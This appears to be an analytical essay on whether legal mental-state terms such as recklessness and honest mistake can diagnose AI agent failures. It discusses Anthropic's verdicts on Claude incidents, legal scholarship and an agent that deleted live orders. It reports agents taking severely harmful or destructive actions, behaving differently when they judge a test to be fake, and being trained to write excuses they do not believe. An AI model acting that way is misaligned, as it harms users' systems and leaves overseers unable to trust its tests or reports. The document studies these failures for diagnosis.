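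The contrary reading of Mythos 5 deserves more weight than Anthropic's change of mind might suggest. When Anthropic added evidence of a real system, the model wrote that the target might be real far more often, with the rate rising from 11% to 88%. But when asked whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged this in only 17% of answers, up from 10%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model may have mentioned the possibility and dismissed it without ever taking the risk seriously. If so, it was guilty of badly biased reasoning but was less reckless than the jump to 88% implies. It still continued after admitting a chance of harm, which supports the harsher verdict.

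### How firm the verdicts are

The evidence for three of the four incidents comes from a single run, and the methods for examining the incidents have known faults. Models answered differently depending on whether Anthropic asked a general question, such as what was going on, or asked directly about the real internet. In the longer replays, another Claude model made up the responses from the internet. The replays also began after the agent had done questionable things, which may have encouraged it to continue. Language models graded most of the results, and people could not check all of them.

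Anthropic says it most trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have more experience with them. For judging whether a belief was sincere, resampling seems more trustworthy, because it does not depend on the model's honesty about itself. The July account was wrong because it relied on the written reasoning. Anthropic is also most confident in comparisons between conditions, which include the evidence on Opus 4.7's belief about permission. An exact rate from a single grader, such as the 1% for Mythos 5, is less reliable.

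A deeper problem with simulated tests is that a model may act differently when it thinks the setting is fake. In Anthropic's imitation of these exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly said that the situation was fake in some way. The newer models may have better judgement, or they may be less inclined to conclude that they are in a simulation. cheema makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's later work on Mythos 5.2. The company reported that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, but offered little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, good conduct in a test is weak evidence that a model will behave well on the real internet.

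All of this analysis comes from Anthropic, which trained the models and wrote the prompts. It judged its models more harshly in September than in July, which counts in its favour. It has also agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, for eight weeks at first. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information, but it does not appear to have published its findings yet. The verdicts on Mythos 5 and the Opus 4.6 checkpoint seem the most likely to change, because the Mythos 5 verdict depends so much on how one reads the model's doubts and because Anthropic has examined the Opus 4.6 checkpoint least.

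It is also uncertain how much METR will be able to publish. Anthropic could veto publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a separate METR review based only on Anthropic's own report, but it removed nothing. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. Investigators of the incidents would need to show their evidence for what a model believed, because one confident account of a model's beliefs has already been withdrawn. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript with light redactions, so outsiders can check the most disputed case for themselves.

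## The objection that mental-state standards cannot transfer to machines

The verdicts on the Claude models included terms such as "recklessness" and "negligence", which judges developed for people. Many legal scholars think these terms don't properly apply to software, and some of their reasons are good. The strength of those reasons depends on what we use the terms for.

A court uses them to assign guilt. An investigator can use the same words to diagnose what went wrong, so that it does not happen again. When air accident investigators find that a pilot misread an altimeter and thought the plane was higher than it was, they are describing a state of mind, but they leave any question of guilt to others. The engineers who lost the orders can treat their agent in the same way. The main objections do much more damage to the first use than to the second:

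| Objection | Against finding an AI system guilty | Against diagnosing its error |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems have no intentions | Strong, because courts can hold people to objective standards instead | Weak, because those standards do not identify the cause |
| Excuses have a point only where punishment does | Strong for present systems | Weak, because excuses also show which errors correction would not prevent |
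| Tests built on human error misfire | Strong, because jurors rely on their likeness to the defendant | Partly right, because some failures fit no human category |
| Developers can train a system to look mistaken | Strong, because the excuse would protect whoever arranged it | Serious, but investigators can test for it |

### Risky agents without intentions

If a company could avoid liability for intentional wrongs by having software commit them, it would have a good reason to use software. Ayres and Balkin (2024) start from this danger in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They hold that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do, so a law that depends on intention might protect everyone who uses them.

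They propose two remedies, both familiar from other areas of law. A court can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. It can also ignore intention and hold the people who design and use the program to a standard of conduct, usually reasonable care. Where a human would be liable only for recklessness, knowledge or purpose, the program's designers and users would be liable for failing to act reasonably.

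Ayres and Balkin also argue that the law considers a person's state of mind in order to protect that person's liberty. For example, an American public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Without that rule, people might be afraid to say things that are true and worth saying. A program has no liberty to protect and does not fear being sued, so this reason for a subjective test does not apply to it.

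Suppose someone asks a language model to list a man's crimes and it invents several. Ayres and Balkin see no sense in asking whether the model knew that the list was false. They also reject the comparison with a careless journalist, because we expect journalists to investigate their sources, while a language model only generates text on request. They compare the model with a defective product. On that view, its designers would have to choose training material carefully, filter and test its output, warn users and update the system as new problems appear.

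This is a persuasive way to decide who should pay, and it fits how the tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot. The point about journalists is out of date, though, because many agents now search for sources and run checks before they answer. An investigator can therefore reasonably ask whether an agent did its research.

The presumption of intention would misdiagnose the mistaken agent as a saboteur, because losing live orders is a foreseeable consequence of deleting an unchecked table. English law once had a similar rule for people. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), the House of Lords held that a defendant intended a foreseeable result if it was a natural consequence of what he did. According to Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), this position did not last long because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter.

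An objective standard can establish that the company fell short, but the company still has to find out what to repair before it can meet its duty to keep updating the system.

Penalizing a model for calibrated errors can teach it to refuse useful work, much as fear of lawsuits can deter people from doing such work. Developers therefore have a practical reason to treat honest errors differently from other errors, even if a model has no rights.

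### Giving the legal terms a meaning for machines

Other scholars think that a machine can meet the legal definitions. Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, set out three models that later writers still use:

- *Perpetration via another.* Someone uses the AI system to commit a crime, as a thief might send a small child into a shop to steal. The system is an innocent instrument, and the user or programmer is guilty.
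- *Natural probable consequence.* The user or programmer did not plan the crime, but it was a natural and probable consequence of what they did, and they should have foreseen it.
- *Direct liability.* The AI system is itself guilty if it meets every element of the offence, including the state of mind.

Only direct liability requires the system to have a state of mind. In *AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (2020), Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor considered whether a system could have one, drawing on belief-desire-intention program design. A program built this way keeps explicit records of its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has adopted. An investigator could check these records to find out whether the program believed that a table held test data. Language models keep no such records, so researchers have to rely on probes, questions and reruns.

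Ashton takes definitions of intention from criminal law so that developers and courts can apply them to algorithms. A person directly intends whatever he aims at, including the means to his goal, even if it is unlikely to happen. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends the death if he hits. A person obliquely intends a side effect if he knows it is virtually certain to follow from his plan. The standard example is a man who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money but does not want to kill the passengers.

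Ashton expects AI systems to cause harm more often as a side effect than as a goal, because they may pursue a goal single-mindedly and without common sense. The deleted orders are an example of such a side effect. If the agent knew they were live, it obliquely intended to destroy them, even if it only wanted a tidy database. If it honestly took them for test data, it did not know any live orders would be lost, so it lacked that intention. Under this definition, such a mistake of fact therefore negates intent for an AI system as it does for a person.

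Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, sketch tests for purpose and knowledge. On their account, an AI system has the purpose of causing an outcome if it watches for ways to make that outcome more likely and adjusts its behaviour to use them. It knows a fact if it would confirm the fact when asked, would change its plans on learning that the fact was in doubt, and otherwise acts as though the fact were practically certain. This test for knowledge is very close to the working sense of belief that the engineers have been using. Abbott and Sarch accept that applying such tests in court could require difficult and expensive expert evidence.

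Definitions like these are useful before anything goes wrong. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls for designers to build agents that obey human laws. Many laws refer to states of mind. For example, the same false statement to an investor can be fraud or an innocent error, depending on what the speaker believed. An agent that is supposed to avoid fraud needs a way to apply that distinction to itself.

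In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that courts have never needed direct access to minds, because they infer intention from conduct. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), for example, a man who signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious.

They tested whether AI agents behave in ways that would lead a court to infer intention. In 50 trials, an agent had to build a working server with a login system despite missing software, permission errors and corrupted settings. It sometimes gave up, but it never replaced the task with a different one. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, pairs of agents always reached a deal, and they made up budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions. The coding agent Claude Code set up and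 ran the experiments and did the first evaluation with little human steering, so the results need independent repetition.

Persistence is good evidence that an agent acted on purpose, but it does little to show whether the agent was mistaken. An agent that wrongly thinks a table holds test data will work around obstacles to deleting it just as persistently as a saboteur. The invented budget limits are more relevant, because they weren't in the agent's instructions. To tell whether the agent was bluffing or hallucinating, an investigator could ask it privately what its budget was.

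### What an excuse is for

In 2015, Swiss police seized Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend at an online market. The program had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The police later returned the project to the artists without the Ecstasy. Nobody asked whether the program had an excuse, and there seems to be little reason to ask.

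An excuse is a reason not to blame someone who has done something wrong. Blame makes sense for people because they can understand an accusation, resent an unfair one and fear punishment. If a system can do none of these things, calling its error an "honest mistake" seems to be only a kinder way to describe a malfunction.

Abbott and Sarch seriously consider punishing AI but reject the idea. They focus on cases where a system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and the law cannot reasonably trace the act to a guilty human. In one of their examples, a university uses a program to buy class materials for new students. The program learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material, and students die, even though its programmers and users took reasonable care.

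In their view, punishment is justified only if it does more good than harm, respects limits such as not punishing people beyond what they deserve, and works better than the alternatives. They see some benefits in punishing AI systems. Present systems would not respond to the threat of punishment, but owners would lose money if a court had a system destroyed, so developers might take more care. Victims might also feel that the state had recognised the wrong done to them.

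They also think the law could get around an AI system's apparent lack of a guilty mind. Courts could attribute a human's state of mind to the system, legislatures could create offences for AI that require no fault, or courts and legislatures could both adopt definitions like the ones for purpose and knowledge.

The proposal to convict AI systems fails mainly because there are better alternatives. Convicting an AI system would require the law to recognise it as a legal person, which might encourage people to treat machines as human and lead to AI systems gaining more and more rights. Abbott and Sarch prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, together with wider civil liability. One option is to make a designated "Responsible Person" answerable for each system. Gervais and Nay also reject direct criminal liability, because nobody can punish, deter or shame the system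 and its developer or user bears the cost anyway.

Some people may want to see AI punished regardless. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) warns of a "satisfaction gap" if the law's response does not meet the public's expectations. That risk is a reason to find out what victims need, but it does not make a system guilty.

The objection is therefore right about guilt, at least for systems like today's. But excuses also help us decide what to correct, even when blame does not apply. If a boy gets the time wrong because the clock has stopped, his father's shouting will not make him better at telling the time. An honest and reasonable mistake does not come from carelessness or ill will, so trying to make the person more careful or better intentioned will not prevent the next one. This matters for anything that changes when we correct it, including models, which developers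 correct through training. The engineers can decide that the agent's mistake calls for a better table name rather than retraining without considering whether the agent deserves blame.

### Companies and trading programs

Courts already attribute mental states to companies, even though companies have no brains. An American court can treat an employee's knowledge or intention as the company's if the employee was doing their job and acting at least partly in the company's interests. Some courts also combine what different employees knew. Hallevy, whom Abbott and Sarch quote, sees "no substantive legal difference" between holding companies and AI systems criminally liable.

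Combining what different parts of a company know can help a court, but it would confuse the engineers. Their operations team knew that the business ran on "orders_staging", and the agent knew that it was deleting "orders_staging". If we combine the two, the company knowingly destroyed its own live orders, even though possibly no person or machine in it knew this was happening. The engineers would learn more from finding that nobody had put the two pieces of knowledge together. Abbott and Sarch describe a narrower version of the rule, which attributes combined knowledge to a company only if the company culpably obstructed the flow of information.

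Another approach treats the company as at fault in its own right. Suppose a manufacturer learns through its employees that waste from its factory is seeping into a town's drinking water, and it carries on as before. Abbott and Sarch think this shows too little regard for the town's interests, whatever any one manager felt. This approach suits AI agents better, because fault then depends on whether information that reached the agent changed what the agent did.

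According to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years every kind of non-human legal person, from Roman associations to companies, Hindu idols and rivers, has acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent, by contrast, may act without any identifiable human in that position. This difference counts heavily against using companies as a model for AI guilt. It matters less for diagnosis, since engineers can question their agent as often as they like and, unlike a court dealing with a board of directors, can rerun it.

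In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge mattered when a computer program made the trades. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. After a fault at the exchange, B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers of the ether had made a mistake and that B2C2 could not take advantage of it. That argument required B2C2 to have known about the mistake, but programs had made the trades on both sides, and no human had agreed to them individually.

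A majority of four judges found Quoine liable for reversing the trades, as Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports. They looked for the relevant knowledge in the mind of B2C2's programmer, Mr Boonen. According to the law firm RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*, the majority reasoned that a program like B2C2's works within limits the programmer sets and generally does only what the programmer told it to do.

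The court asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone who was mistaken would accept the program's offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the judges considered his knowledge from when he wrote the program until the contract was made. Asia Law Network reports that they found no actual knowledge of the mistake. They also held that the traders' mistake was about how the exchange worked, and that this kind of mistake could not undo the contracts.

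This method suits a program whose author chose its rules. It would not help much with the deleted orders, because nobody at the AI developer had a belief about "orders_staging" or wrote a rule for classifying it. The period the court considered is more useful. If the developer learned in January that its agents often mistook live tables for test tables, and left them running unchanged, that knowledge should count against it in judging the March deletion.

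Lord Mance dissented in *Quoine*. In a passage that Ashton quotes, he wrote that the law must adapt to algorithms and AI to produce "the results that reason and justice would lead one to expect". He would have considered how the trades would look to a reasonable trader who knew about them. His approach is closer to Ayres and Balkin's, because a court can apply it even if nobody behind the program had any relevant thoughts.

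### How people judge a robot that knew

A jury judging an AI system's state of mind would bring ordinary habits of thought to the task. Stuart and Kneer tested some of those habits in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021). They recruited 614 people in the United States through an online marketplace and excluded those who failed an attention check or answered too quickly, which left 513.

Each person read one version of a short story in which Jarvis spreads a new fertiliser on a farm's potato fields and pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company working for the farm, or a robot that could make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not. The story ended either with a dry season in which many people fell seriously ill, or with heavy rain that diluted the fertiliser so that nobody did. Each of the twelve versions had about 43 readers.

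Readers rated on seven-point scales how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution or wanted it. The table shows how much of the variation in their answers each factor explained, after setting aside what the other factors explained:

| Rating | Whether Jarvis knew | Human, company or robot | Whether people fell ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 18.9% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
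| Blame | 21.9% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| Knowledge | 57.4% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Desire | 13.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

What Jarvis knew affected readers' judgments far more than whether Jarvis was a robot, a human or a company. To check whether readers were using "knew" loosely for the robot, Stuart and Kneer also offered other descriptions, including "knew" in quotation marks and "had information". Readers did not prefer these for the robot any more than for the human or the company.

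The result is limited because readers learned from the story what Jarvis knew. It shows that people are willing to say that a robot knows things, and that they condemn a robot that knowingly does harm roughly as they would condemn a person. It does not show that they could work out from a log what a robot knew, as a jury or an investigator would have to. Stuart and Kneer also accept that people could be mistaken in blaming machines at all.

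In one odd exception, readers blamed the robot less than the human or the company when people fell ill, whether or not the robot had known about the pollution. When the robot did know, they even blamed it less if its action made people ill than if rain prevented any harm, though this difference was only just statistically significant. Stuart and Kneer suspect that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. They warn that robots trained on such reactions might learn to prefer riskier actions.

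The same tendency could affect an investigation. A reviewer who already knows that the company lost a month of orders may shift attention to the people who set up the agent, and may judge the agent more leniently than its log justifies. The engineers could guard against this by having someone assess the log before that person learns what the table contained.

### Errors that no person would make

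In *R v Moloney*, a murder case that Ashton discusses, the trial judge told the jury that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see what he had intended. They had to judge his intent from what he did, what he said and the circumstances. Being human, like the defendant, helps jurors judge intent, just as it helps them weigh a claim of self-defence.

Jurors can't rely on their own experience to understand a machine as they can with a person. Abbott and Sarch imagine a self-driving car that deliberately drives into people wearing striped shirts because two expert programmers' contributions interact in a way that neither could have foreseen. Jurors may also mistake an ordinary model error for a lie because it seems so absurd, or accept a plausible excuse because a human who gave it would probably be telling the truth.

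An investigator can rely on other evidence. Ashton points out that, with access to an algorithm, we can observe how likely it judged a result to be. That is too optimistic for language models, because researchers can read their internal states only in part, and Ashton adds that some learning systems never predict the results of their actions. But the engineers can also return a copy of the agent to the moment before the deletion, change one fact, and see what it does, without having to imagine being the agent.

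The objection is still partly right, because some failures fit no human category. In another of Abbott and Sarch's examples, a self-driving car tries to reduce the shadows on the street, because fewer shadows correlate with better scores for reliable driving. Pedestrians cast shadows, so the car runs them over. Abbott and Sarch suspect that a court would call this intentional, since hitting pedestrians is the car's means to its goal.

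That verdict may be correct in law, but an engineer would find no hostility towards pedestrians in the car. The car also hasn't mistaken a pedestrian for something else. Its training gave it the wrong goal, and neither better evidence nor more careful checking would help. A good diagnosis should identify the wrong goal as the cause, without forcing the case into one of the four levels of fault.

The concept of belief can also fail to apply. Mythos 5's answers about its attack may have depended on one state and its decision to attack on another. If further tests confirmed this, calling either state the model's belief would be misleading. The investigator should report the mismatch and treat it as the problem to fix.

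### Training a system to look mistaken

The example of the smaller penalty for an innocent-looking deletion showed that training can teach an agent to write excuses it does not believe. A developer could also produce an agent that really is mistaken whenever a mistake is convenient. Ashton raises a similar possibility, that an algorithm could avoid intending a harm by misjudging how likely the harm is.

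Suppose a developer rewards agents for finishing clean-up jobs quickly and never checks what they deleted. Agents that tend to assume data is test data will finish sooner, so training will favour that tendency. Eventually an agent may mistake a live table of orders for test data, say in answer to neutral questions that it is test data, and stop deleting it if someone says plainly that the orders are live. The agent would pass tests for sincerity because it believes what it says. If an honest belief were a complete excuse, the developer would have created that excuse through its choice of rewards.

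To judge guilt, a court can look at the developer. *Quoine* suggests considering what the developer knew from the time it built the agent until the harm occurred. Gervais and Nay add that if developers deliberately decline to test how an opaque system behaves under stress, a court might infer that they had the knowledge they avoided. The developers could not then defend themselves by showing that the agent was sincere.

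For diagnosis, investigators can check whether the errors follow the incentive. They could prepare 100 live tables and 100 test tables that are equally hard to tell apart, and give the agent two separate jobs. In one, it finishes sooner if it finds many test tables to delete. In the other, it finishes sooner if it finds many live tables to copy to a new server. The results might look like this:

| Job | Live tables taken for test | Test tables taken for live |
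|---|---|---|
| Delete test tables | 30 | 2 |
| Copy live tables | 4 | 27 |

An agent that is merely confused by table names should make similar errors in both jobs, because the tables are the same. In these invented results, the errors reverse when the incentive does, so the agent's reading of the evidence depends on which job it is trying to finish. The engineers should then treat the problem as biased reasoning that training has instilled, even though the agent believes what it says.

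A developer that knew about this experiment could train an agent to pass it, so outside investigators should keep the tables and jobs secret. Passing many unfamiliar tests is also much harder than writing a convincing sentence in a log. To appear to believe that a table holds test data, the agent would have to act accordingly in every job where the belief mattered, even when this lost it a reward. An agent that did so would believe it, in the working sense of the word. The agent would then be honest, and the company would have good grounds for a complaint against whoever trained it.
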